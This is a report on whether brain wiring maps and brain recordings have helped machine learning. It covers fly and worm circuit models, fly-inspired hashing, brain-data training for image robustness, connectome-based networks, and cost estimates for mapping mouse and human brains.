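The team trained 50 models this way and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also identified the fly's two families of motion detectors, T4 and T5.

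The researchers then removed parts of the recipe to see which ones had mattered.

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Which cells detect direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on motion | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random settings, no training | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Individual connections and signs without synapse counts, trained | Good | Good | Poor |
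| Only which cell types connect, trained | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Detailed wiring was therefore essential but not enough, because the researchers also had to know what the circuit was for. That was easy for motion detection, but nobody knows what task to train a model of a piece of mouse cortex on, and cortical circuits probably perform many tasks.

The trained models also show how a T4 cell might tell one direction from the other. A bright edge on one side of the cell's field of view excites it quickly, while an edge on the other side inhibits it after a delay. Suppose the edge takes 50 milliseconds to cross between the two sides and the inhibition takes 50 milliseconds to arrive:

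1. If the edge moves in the preferred direction, it reaches the exciting side at 0 milliseconds. It reaches the inhibiting side at 50, so the inhibition arrives at 100, by which time the cell has already responded.
2. If the edge moves the other way, it reaches the inhibiting side first. The inhibition arrives at 50 milliseconds, together with the excitation, and cancels it.

Experiments on flies support this mechanism. It is also an algorithm in Marr's sense, because an engineer could build it without any neurons.

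The 50 models disagreed about the type of T4 cell that prefers upward motion in real flies. Some predicted a preference for upward motion, some for downward motion, and some no preference. The average error on the motion task was only slightly lower for the correct, upward group than for the downward group (5.297 versus 5.316, a difference of less than 0.4 percent). But a single experimental fact, that these cells prefer upward motion, was enough to rule out the wrong models, and the remaining models were also right about two of the cell's inputs. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same remedy in theory.

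The method works best when each neuron connects to few others. The team tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, rebuilding each from its wiring and its task. When 10 percent of possible connections existed, the typical correlation between real and predicted activity was 0.85. When 80 percent existed, it fell to 0.38, although adding rough measurements of connection strength raised it above 0.9. Real brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging, but not all of them repeat the same wiring hundreds of times. That repetition helped keep the number of unknowns down to 734.

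### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did no training at all. They simulated more than 125,000 neurons of the fly's brain using one of the simplest models of a spiking cell:

τ · dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

The voltage v drifts back to its resting value v₀ of −52 millivolts, with τ equal to 20 milliseconds. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each incoming spike raises or lowers g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and g then fades over about 5 milliseconds. With these values, around 160 excitatory synapses have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire. The team adjusted only the 0.275 and took the other values from earlier work. Every neuron in the model has the same values.

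The first test was feeding. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In the model, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time the team stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one of 100 simulations.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and four did. That is 95 percent accuracy, but always predicting "no" would have scored 87 percent, because only 14 types caused extension. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of those 14 types, with only one false alarm.

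Altogether the team tested 164 predictions about feeding and about how flies groom their antennae, and 91 percent held, or 84 percent without the 106-type experiment. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to weak salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. Experiments showed that they do suppress feeding and that, as the model also predicted, the effect is too weak to overcome a strong sugar solution.

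The model did much better than results from the worm would suggest. One reason may be that feeding and grooming are short reflexes in which signals run from the senses to the muscles. The model's failures fit that explanation. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so it can't represent a neuron that works by switching off another's background activity. It also did badly on a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

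### A simulated fly that follows smells

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, gave the same kind of model a body. They used a newer map that also includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs, and left all the neurons' settings at Shiu and colleagues' values. The model's 172,433 neurons controlled a simulated fly that searched for odour sources behind walls and reached 95 percent of them. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping the number and signs of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18 percent.

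The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the steering rule by hand. In outline, it is

turn = valence × (odour on one side − odour on the other)

The wiring supplies only the valence, a number for how strongly the smell attracts the fly. It averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the random wiring. When the team removed the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, the fly still walked normally but found nothing. When they then fixed the valence at 1.44 by hand, the fly found every source again. A single constant could replace everything the mushroom body contributed to the search. The researchers acknowledge that the connectome may not compute the turn.

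Their tests without the body are better evidence about the wiring. They chose 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and they wrote down the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's incoming synapses. One failure was in the fly's escape reflex, where the main command neuron could not activate the neuron for the jumping muscle. In a real fly, those two neurons also have an electrical link, which the map leaves out. When the team added a substitute equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the pathway worked.

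The model was least realistic in its sense of smell. A given odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the smell-encoding cells in a real mushroom body, but it activated 68 percent of them in the model, and most stayed active after the odour had gone. This disrupted the model's learning. The team paired a smell with punishment by weakening certain synapses, as dopamine does in real flies, and the simulated fly learned to avoid the smell. But it avoided the smell just as much after punishment alone. When the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent, the fly avoided the smell only after the smell and punishment had occurred together. Counting synapses would not have revealed that this strength was wrong.

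Other groups train the connection between brain and body, and their results are harder to interpret. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, for example, uses the fly's wiring as the architecture of a controller. Minnick and colleagues mention a study that used a trained decoder to link a worm's connectome to a fly's body, which then walked like a fly. Since a worm has no legs, the ability to walk must have come from the training.

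### Predicting, explaining and copying

A model can predict a brain's activity without using the brain's wiring. The best-known example is the digital twin of mouse visual cortex published alongside the MICrONS map in 2025. A digital twin is a network trained on recordings to predict how a particular piece of brain will respond. This one also predicted responses to kinds of images it wasn't trained on. But as with Stanford's planned model, accurate predictions don't show that it works the way a brain does.

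A stricter test is to change the brain and see whether the model still predicts what happens. A model that passes is more likely to work for the same reasons as the brain. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues compared standard networks with biologically constrained ones in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. The assessment published with their paper found compelling evidence that the constraints help a model predict accurately in new conditions. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) proposes a similar test for future models, which would estimate missing synapse strengths from images that also show molecules.

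Such tests may be manageable in flies. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* used a simplified model of the whole brain and found that the model's activity splits into small, largely independent circuits. Biologists still have to test this in real flies, but if it holds, they could study one circuit at a time.

Jain and Lichtman want to change what counts as understanding a brain. They propose three benchmarks: simulating a circuit's activity accurately, predicting what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generating artificial connectomes that are indistinguishable from real ones. They argue that evolution has left brains with so many accidents and makeshift fixes that there may be no simple explanation a person could follow.

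This standard is sensible for medicine, where a doctor mainly needs to know what a treatment will do, but it is too weak for building AI. Jonas and Kording's simulation of the 6502 meets the first two benchmarks perfectly, but someone who had only the simulation would still not know what a register was. An accurate simulation does make it much easier to look for an explanation, since it allows unlimited experiments. The account of how T4 cells work, for example, came partly from taking a model apart.

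Even a good explanation may not be new to engineers. Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed essentially the T4 mechanism in 1965, after recording from rabbits' eyes. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied the fly's visual wiring without any training or simulation of a task, and predicted that six types of neuron help it recognise shapes by detecting the orientation of lines. If recordings confirm this, it will be a good example of reading function from structure, but Hubel and Wiesel already found orientation detection in cats, and engineers have used it for decades. None of these fly studies reports an algorithm that would be new to machine learning.

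This may partly be because the researchers chose circuits that biologists already understood well, so that they could check their models against known answers. A method that reliably recovers known algorithms might later find new ones in circuits that nobody understands.

### Asking how a brain learns

Like Marblestone, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers should explain a network by how it learns instead of by its trained weights. An engineer can write fewer than 100 lines of code that train a network to recognise objects. People can understand those lines, but not the millions of weights that training produces.

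They attribute the difference to how far each skill can be compressed. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and recognising everyday objects is probably even harder to reduce to rules. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No short formula generates facts like these, so a brain has to learn them from the world and store an enormous number of them.

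The learning procedure is also more useful to an engineer than a finished set of weights, which does only the task it was trained for. Someone who knows how the network learned can build another one for a different task. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise connectomics researchers to concentrate on large-scale anatomy and recurring patterns of connection, which genes probably specify. The exact partners of each neuron probably depend on learning.

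The argument also helps explain the results in flies. Much of the wiring that detects motion or responds to sugar is innate and does a fairly simple job, so it can be explained briefly. By this reasoning, maps should reveal the most about innate circuits and the least about what a mammal's cortex has learned.

A single snapshot of the wiring reveals little about the learning procedure, which is what an AI engineer would most want from the cortex. Minnick and colleagues took their fly's learning rule, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses, from experiments on living flies. They also had to supply the punishment signal themselves.

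Jain and Lichtman suggest comparing maps of animals at different ages or after different kinds of training. This could show which connections learning adds, removes or strengthens. Worm researchers have made a start, and by 2021 they had completed eight connectomes in two years.

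## Whether brain data and brain circuits have improved machine learning

Engineers can copy a brain circuit into a machine-learning system, or train the system on brain recordings, without understanding how the brain works, and then measure whether the system improves. Several groups have done this since 2017, and their results depend heavily on what they compared the new system with. It is fairly easy to beat the same network without the brain-inspired part, but harder to beat the best ordinary method for the task or to show that the biology, rather than something simpler that came with it, caused the improvement.

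### Searching the way a fly smells

The clearest case of an algorithm taken from a brain circuit comes from the fruit fly's sense of smell. A fly that has learned to avoid one smell should also avoid nearly identical smells, so its brain needs to give similar smells similar codes. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, noticed that a program that looks for similar images among billions needs such codes too, because comparing the images directly takes too long.

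The usual solution is locality-sensitive hashing. It multiplies the numbers describing an item by random weights, adds up the results, and repeats this with a few other sets of weights. The totals form a short code, and similar items tend to get similar codes.

The fly does something slightly different:

1. About 50 types of smell receptor respond to an odour. The circuit adjusts the signals so that their average is about the same for weak and strong smells.
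2. The signals spread out to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each adds up the signals from about six inputs, which in the 2017 model were chosen at random.
3. A single inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5 percent of Kenyon cells. The cells that are still firing are the smell's tag.

Suppose a fly had only five inputs and six Kenyon cells, each cell summed two of the inputs, and the two most active cells formed the tag. Smell A produces signals of 9, 2, 7, 1 and 3. Smell B is similar, with 8, 3, 7, 2 and 2, and smell C is different, with 1, 8, 2, 7 and 4. The two most active cells for each smell are in bold.

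| Inputs the cell adds | Smell A | Smell B | Smell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | **16** | **15** | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 5 | **15** |
| 1 and 5 | **12** | 10 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 | 5 | **12** |
| 1 and 2 | 11 | **11** | 9 |

A and B share one of their two active cells, and C shares none with either. Ordinary hashing might weight the five signals by 0.5, −1.2, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, which gives totals of 7.7 for A, 5.6 for B and −9.2 for C. These totals also put A near B, but each one takes ten operations, whereas a Kenyon cell with two inputs takes two. The 30 operations needed for three ordinary totals are therefore enough for 15 Kenyon cells.

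Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method by having it find the 200 items most similar to a given one in collections of 10,000 images or words. With the shortest codes, it scored 44.8 percent on handwritten digits, against 16.0 percent for ordinary hashing. The Salk Institute offered the method for licensing and mentioned a patent application in *Brain Inspired Algorithms for Improving Similarity Search* (2018). Other researchers have since adapted it, for example to search gene-activity data from single cells in *Using DenseFly algorithm for cell searching on massive scRNA-seq datasets*.

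The advantage shrinks under a stricter comparison. Senge (2026), in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, repeated the experiment and again found that the fly method scored about three times as high as ordinary hashing on digits with short codes. But the best-scoring version did about 98 times as much arithmetic as the ordinary method. The 2017 study had matched the arithmetic for a smaller version, which also won. When Senge gave ordinary hashing as much arithmetic as the larger version, ordinary hashing did better on every dataset. The fly method still achieves more per active cell, which could be useful on neuromorphic chips if it is the active units that use energy, though Senge did not test this.

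Senge also replaced the random connections with the real ones from four fly connectomes, which didn't exist in 2017. As a control, he scrambled which inputs connected to each Kenyon cell but kept each cell's number of connections. The real wiring did a median of 1.6 percent worse than the scrambled wiring. Connecting every input to the same number of Kenyon cells improved the search by about 4 to 6 percent on average. In real flies, some inputs connect to many more cells than others, perhaps because certain smells, such as food, matter more to the fly. A brain's wiring suits the animal's needs, which differ from the requirements of general search.

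The principle of random expansion has been more useful than the fly's specific wiring. *FlyPrompt* (2026) applies random expansion to continual learning. It adds several small expert modules to a vision model that has already been trained, and uses the expanded signals to decide which module should handle each image. On one standard image collection, it ended with 86.8 percent accuracy, against 80.9 percent for the best rival in its comparison. The method has other new parts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the expansion. The expansion also again uses random connections rather than copying the fly's wiring.

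### The mouse as a second teacher

Brain recordings can also give a network extra information during training. An image classifier normally learns from labels such as "cat" or "dog". In his interview with Patel, Marblestone described adding a second task, which is to predict how a brain responds to the same picture. The loss then becomes

L = L_task + α · L_brain

L_task is the usual error on the labels, and L_brain is the mismatch between the network and the brain. The weight α sets how much L_brain counts. At zero, the recordings have no effect, and at a very high value the network would match the brain at the expense of fitting the labels. A label records only a picture's category, while the activity of thousands of neurons also reflects which pictures the brain treats as alike. A network that learned this might be harder to mislead.

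Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried this with mice. They showed 5,100 greyscale photographs to awake mice and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the two patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then penalised an image classifier whenever its own internal similarity, s, differed from the mouse's:

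L_brain = [arctanh(s_network) − arctanh(s_mouse)]²

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale. If the network's similarity for two photographs is 0.9 and the mouse's is 0.3, the penalty is about 1.35. If training lowers the network's similarity to 0.35, the penalty falls to about 0.003.

With the heaviest random noise added to the test images, the classifier got about 50 percent right, compared with about 20 percent for the same network without the mouse data. It lost only a little accuracy on clean images. When the group scrambled the mouse similarities as a control, the scrambled data also helped, but less, so some of the benefit came simply from having an extra constraint.

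This matters more for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. In one test, the smallest change that fooled the network had a median size of 0.0025 without mouse data, 0.0030 with the scrambled data and 0.0034 with the real data, so the scrambled data produced more than half of the gain. The best ordinary defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. It reached 0.029, over eight times the mouse-trained network's score. Li and colleagues replied that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and does badly on kinds of attack the network wasn't trained on, and that engineers could combine the two methods.

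IARPA, the agency behind MICrONS, funded this work, which is one of the more direct attempts to use recordings from mouse cortex to improve machine learning. It produced a real improvement, but the test was small and the method performed far worse than the leading defence.

### Why recordings are the bottleneck

The raw recordings did not improve Li and colleagues' results nearly as much. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and most of the photographs appeared only once. The group had to train another network to predict the neurons' responses, then use its less noisy predictions in place of the data. For a set of photographs that the mice saw ten times, similarities from single viewings had a correlation of 0.39 with the averaged ones, compared with 0.73 for the predicted similarities.

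Brain data is also scarce. Marblestone pointed out that anyone can buy huge numbers of labelled cat pictures, but that matching brain activity is much harder to collect. He said AI developers would already be training on brain signals if every phone were also a brain scanner. The 5,000 photographs that Li and colleagues used for training make about 12.5 million pairs, but all of those pairs are drawn from the same small set of photographs.

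Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a scanner. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 84,000 years to read the 11 trillion words that Llama 3.1 405B trained on, without stopping. The 14,000 hours of imaging that Stanford plans would cover about 0.002 percent of those words, even if the volunteers did nothing but read. The recordings don't need to cover all the training data, since the mice never saw the images that the classifier was learning to label. But with fewer recordings, each one has to improve the model more.

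Researchers have since tried other sources of brain data. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a network trained jointly on labelled images and brain recordings from monkeys. Another group used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and reported its result in the title *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness* (2024).

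Engineers may be able to get the benefit without brain data, which is a more serious problem for its advocates. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced the similarities measured from mouse brain activity with ones calculated from the images' pixels. This also made networks more robust, and it required no animals.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier recordings of mouse cortex, where the noise in neurons' responses seems to be greatest in directions that don't matter for the task. The researchers added similar noise to a small network, shaped using the network's own responses to altered images. Under a strong attack, the network recognised 55 percent of clothing items, compared with 24 percent for a network with unshaped noise and none for a network without noise. Noise suited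 to one everyday kind of damage, such as blur, gave little protection against other kinds, and strong noise reduced accuracy on clean images.

Li and colleagues wrote that the most important question was why brain data helped machine learning, because engineers who knew the principle could use it without large-scale recordings. The recordings would then be most valuable early on, as a source of ideas, and a company would not need to keep collecting them to train its products.

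### A model visual cortex at the front

Another way to avoid the shortage is to build what neuroscientists already know into the network. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first tested how well 30 vision networks predicted recordings from 102 neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. The networks that predicted the recordings better were also harder to fool (correlation 0.85).

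They then replaced the first stage of standard networks with a fixed model of that part of the cortex. Its filters respond to edges and stripes, with sizes and angles drawn from measurements of real cells. Half its units behave like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells and half like their complex cells. The model also adds random noise that grows as a unit becomes more active, as in real neurons. The later stages learn as usual. The table gives the percentage of images that each version of one network, ResNet50, classified correctly.

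| Version | Clean images | Adversarial attacks | Noise, blur and other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Training on noisy and restyled images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
| Visual cortex model in front | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

The cortex model has the best average over attacks and damage, at 45.6 percent against 42.3 for adversarial training. It doesn't come first in any column, but each of the other methods was good against only attacks or only damage. It also has the practical advantage of needing no special training. But the attacks were fairly mild. The strongest of one type changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full range, while adversarial training had used changes four times as large. Stronger attacks would probably have favoured adversarial training.

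Dapello and colleagues removed parts of the model to find out which ones had helped. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, most of the gain over the standard network. But adding noise alone to an ordinary network produced less than half of the total improvement, so the noise and the filters worked best together.

The detailed measurements mattered much less against attacks. When the group drew the filters' properties evenly from the biological range, instead of matching how common each was in real cortex, accuracy under attack hardly changed. Accuracy on damaged images fell by 1.1 points, which was nearly all of the 1.2 points the whole model had gained there. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), a follow-up with smaller images, treats the match with V1, the primary visual cortex, as more important. The two results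 are compatible if precise measurements help with everyday damage, while protection against attacks comes mostly from noise and roughly the right filters.

Either way, the useful knowledge came from recordings of single cells, as it had for convolutional networks.

### Nineteen neurons to steer a car

The brain-inspired project with the best-known commercial offshoot is based on the worm. *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (2020), by Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues, describes a controller for self-driving cars. An ordinary convolutional network reduces the camera's picture of the road to 32 features, and 19 artificial neurons with 253 synapses turn these into a steering command. The neurons are arranged in four groups for sensing, processing, deciding and acting, as in some of the worm's circuits. The individual connections within this layout were chosen at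 random, and training on human driving set their strengths.

Each neuron follows an equation of roughly this form:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) · x + f · A

Here x is the neuron's state, τ is its basic reaction time, A is a level towards which the input pushes the state, and f depends on the input. The input therefore changes how quickly the neuron reacts. If τ is one second and f is zero, a disturbance fades over about one second. If f rises to 9 per second, the disturbance fades over about a tenth of a second.

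The controller kept a car in its lane with only 19 neurons, far fewer than the standard recurrent networks it was compared with, and it coped better with noisy images. A person can also inspect each neuron to see what it contributes to the steering. But that count excludes the convolutional network, which processes the images and holds most of the adjustable numbers. Staying in a lane is also a small part of driving, and the study did not test whether the worm's real connections would have worked better than random ones.

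Lechner, Hasani and two colleagues from MIT founded Liquid AI in 2023 to build general-purpose models on related ideas, and the company raised $250 million the following year. Its LFM2 language models, released in 2025, are designed to run on phones and laptops. They combine short convolutions, whose strength depends on the input, with the attention mechanism used by other language models. The company traces the input-dependent part to its earlier networks. But as its models grew, it moved towards the methods other developers were using, and nothing in LFM2's design is recognisable as a worm's wiring.

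### Starting from a real connectome

The most direct test of a brain map is to use it as a neural network's architecture and train the strengths of the connections. The result means little unless the network is compared with a random one in which each neuron has as many incoming and outgoing connections (its degree) as its counterpart in the map. If the brain's wiring still performs better, the reason must be which neurons connect to which.

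*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) showed that the measured benefit of brain wiring can depend on the control. A network with the wiring of the fly's visual system learned to detect motion no better than a random one when both started from the same untrained settings. It had appeared much better in an earlier comparison, where both networks started from settings already trained for the fly's wiring. The fly network was also less active, which had looked like better efficiency, but this difference disappeared when each neuron in the random network also had the same number of connections as in the fly network.

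Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) found the opposite in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They turned the male fly's connectome into a network with one unit per neuron and 25.6 million connections, and trained it to add whole numbers with sums up to 100. They trained a second copy to match sequences of touch signals on a fly's legs to English descriptions with a 100-word vocabulary. The table lists these results beside Dhiman's and Senge's.

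| Task and measure | Real fly wiring | Rewired, same degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, accuracy | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Matching touch to descriptions, accuracy | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Detecting motion, error after five training steps (lower is better) | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Searching for similar smells, precision score | 0.406 | 0.415 |

Cho and colleagues ran the stronger test of rewiring. Their controls kept only about 0.6 percent of the original connections, and in a separate comparison the real wiring outperformed all 20 rewired versions on the description task. Dhiman's swaps moved at most a third of the connections, so his control kept most of the fly's wiring. He also trained for only five or ten steps. He showed that earlier comparisons were unfair, but his results don't rule out that the wiring sometimes helps.

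Two simple features of the fly's wiring may explain its advantage on addition and descriptions. About 30 percent of connections in the fly's brain have a matching connection in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5 percent in the rewired networks. The fly's paths from touch inputs to outputs are also longer. An engineer could build either feature into a random network without mapping a brain. Cho and colleagues suggest testing controls that keep such features.

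In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, a controller with the fly's wiring was faster at learning to imitate walking than rewired and fully random versions, and it also beat an ordinary layered network with more parameters. But *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) found that the result of its own test depended on how the random control treated the connections at the senses and muscles.

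Animals, unlike software, also need to keep their nerve fibres short. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) found that randomly rewiring the fly's brain made its total wiring much longer, so it also tested random networks trimmed to the fly's total. A connectome might use wiring efficiently and still offer little to machine learning researchers, because the connections in their networks are entries in a computer's memory.

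Real wiring can beat random wiring matched for size, density and degree, but not reliably. Random wiring is also a weak comparison for an AI engineer. On the description task, Cho and colleagues' conventional recurrent network with the same number of weights was a weak comparison too. It scored 8.7 percent, below the 16.7 percent expected by chance, so it had evidently failed to learn the task. In the motion experiments described earlier, the trained fly models were useful for predicting how cells behave, but they were poor at machine vision. Their error was about 5.3, only about 8 percent lower than the 5.77 that a model would get by always reporting no motion, according to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026).

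### No known use in leading systems

No leading AI system is known to use fly hashing, train on brain recordings, contain a model of the visual cortex or take its wiring from a connectome. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so some may have tried these methods. Marblestone told Patel that he had talked to AI laboratories about funding brain mapping seven or eight years earlier and found little interest, though he thought they might be more receptive now.

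The tests give a laboratory little reason to switch to methods drawn from the brain. Most used small networks on tasks such as recognising digits, clothes or tiny photographs, which ordinary methods already handled easily when the images were clean. Dapello and colleagues used larger images, but on networks that are now old. None of the experiments was large enough to show whether the benefit lasts as a model and its data grow, which a company training a frontier model would want to know.

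## Whether brain maps will be ready in time to matter

Tests of brain data in machine learning have so far used small recordings or maps of insect brains. Advocates of mapping expect much more from mammals, whose cortex resembles a person's, but nobody has mapped a mammal's whole brain. Such a map can speed up the development of human-level AI only if researchers finish it, find something useful in it and make that work in large models before engineers succeed without the map.

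### Forty years from worm to fly

The table shows the main steps so far. Accounts of how long the worm took range from ten years to sixteen.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole body | 1986 | 302 | 10–16 years |
| Fly, half of a female brain | 2020 | about 25,000 | 50–100 person-years |
| Fly, whole female brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 33 person-years |
| Fly, male brain and nerve cord | 2026 | over 166,000 | 44 person-years |

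The male fly's map appeared in September. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. It has 125 million connections and came out of a decade-long partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, better software cut the average human work needed to reconstruct a fly neuron from 11.2 hours in 2018 to 19 minutes by 2021.

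The largest complete map has grown about 550-fold since 1986, doubling every 4.4 years. A mouse has about 420 times as many neurons as the male fly's map, or nearly nine doublings, so at that pace a mouse map would arrive around 2065. Growth has been faster since the half-brain map of 2020, with a doubling time of 2.2 years, which would bring a mouse map around 2045. Neither date is a reliable forecast, because the trend rests on only four data points and a mouse's neurons are far longer than a fly's. But the dates suggest how sharply progress would have to speed up for a mouse map to arrive in the 2030s.

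The next complete map will probably be of a larval zebrafish, a vertebrate small enough to scan whole. Software has already traced the cells in several larval brains, and people are now correcting the results. Google has released a preliminary dataset of both the activity and the wiring of one fish's entire brain.

Useful findings may come before a whole mammal brain is mapped. Researchers combined a wiring map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other evidence to model how the circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. However, the circuit resembles the cerebellum, not the cortex.

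### One cubic millimetre out of 500

The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse's brain is still the cubic millimetre from MICrONS, about 1/500 of the whole brain. The Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* reports that current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or around 2 percent, and that NIH is funding several efforts to show over four years that mapping the whole brain is feasible before anyone attempts it. The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping it with existing methods would take decades or centuries, and that finishing within one decade would require new techniques.

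Mapping of the human brain is much further behind. Researchers have scanned about a cubic millimetre of human cortex and identified some 16,000 neurons in it, but they have fully proofread only 104 of them. The Allen Institute, which is helping to prepare for mapping the whole mouse brain, considers electron microscopy of an entire human brain impossible because of the amount of data. It plans instead to map most of the large nerve fibres at lower resolution. That could show which regions are connected, but it would leave out the synapses.

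### The price of a mouse

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British health research foundation Wellcome, proposed a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, or by 2033 to 2038. It found that proofreading would take the most time and money, perhaps 100,000 person-years with the technology available then. Other papers cite higher figures from the same study. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), for example, gives 300,000 to a million person-years.

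Mapping a whole mouse brain would cost billions of dollars. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's estimates to get $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The low end is consistent with recent zebrafish projects, which cost roughly $100 per reconstructed neuron. At that price, the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion.

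Software has improved since then. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe how a team at Google trained its tracing system partly on artificial neuron shapes. The system made 4.4 percent fewer errors, which they expect to save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. Those two numbers imply a total:

157 / 0.044 ≈ 3,570 person-years

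That is far below 100,000, let alone 300,000. The technical paper, *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026), starts from the estimate of 300,000 person-years but divides it by 84, because Google's newest tracing system, PATHFINDER, leaves much less to correct. It then applies the 4.4 percent to the result. The answer therefore depends heavily on which starting estimate one believes.

| Person-years before PATHFINDER | After an 84-fold cut | Time for 500 proofreaders |
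|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,190 | 2.4 years |
| 300,000 | 3,570 | 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11,900 | 24 years |

Even the estimate in the middle row is about 80 times the labour that went into mapping the male fly. The 84-fold figure is also the most favourable one, and it comes from tracing axons in a single block of cortex. Tissue from elsewhere in the brain, or with more damage from slicing, could be harder to trace.

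If the figure holds up, proofreading would no longer be the main expense. Payne's $7 billion for 300,000 person-years is about $23,000 per person-year, so 3,570 person-years would cost about $83 million. Imaging would cost $300 million, more than three times as much.

E11 Bio, which Payne runs, wants to cut both costs. Its barcodes are meant to reduce proofreading, and Payne says light microscopes can image expanded tissue at a tenth of the cost of electron microscopes. In December 2024 he predicted a mouse connectome within five years, with E11 increasing the volume it maps about tenfold each year. He thinks further brains could cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps only $10 million, once someone has paid for the equipment and development.

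In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US Congress fund a $150 million, five-year project to map the brains of five small mammals, at a price approaching $30 million per connectome. The schedule looks very optimistic. A new organisation would release a pilot volume of about 10 cubic millimetres in the first year and a fully segmented mouse brain, 50 times larger, by the end of the second. Both authors lead organisations that work on this technology.

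Marblestone cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent. He told Patel that the first genome cost about $3 billion and that the price then fell roughly a millionfold in ten years, because companies found ways to read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. He expects the switch to light microscopes to cut the cost of brain mapping in a similar way. That could happen, but E11's own target in 2024 was a hundredfold cut, which is already ambitious.

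### Another thousandfold to a human

Marblestone roughly estimates that mapping a human brain would cost a thousand times as much as mapping a mouse brain. If a mouse brain costs $10 million to $30 million to map, a human brain would cost $10 billion to $30 billion.

A factor of a thousand is too low for imaging, because microscopes have to scan the brain's whole volume. A human brain has about 1,300 times as many neurons as a mouse's but more than 2,000 times the volume. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that $100 million worth of one type of microscope would image a mouse brain in 3.75 years and a human brain in about 9,000. Imaging the human brain in ten years would require 900 times as many microscopes, which would cost $90 billion. With electron microscopy at Wellcome's prices, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimates that the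 whole project would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion.

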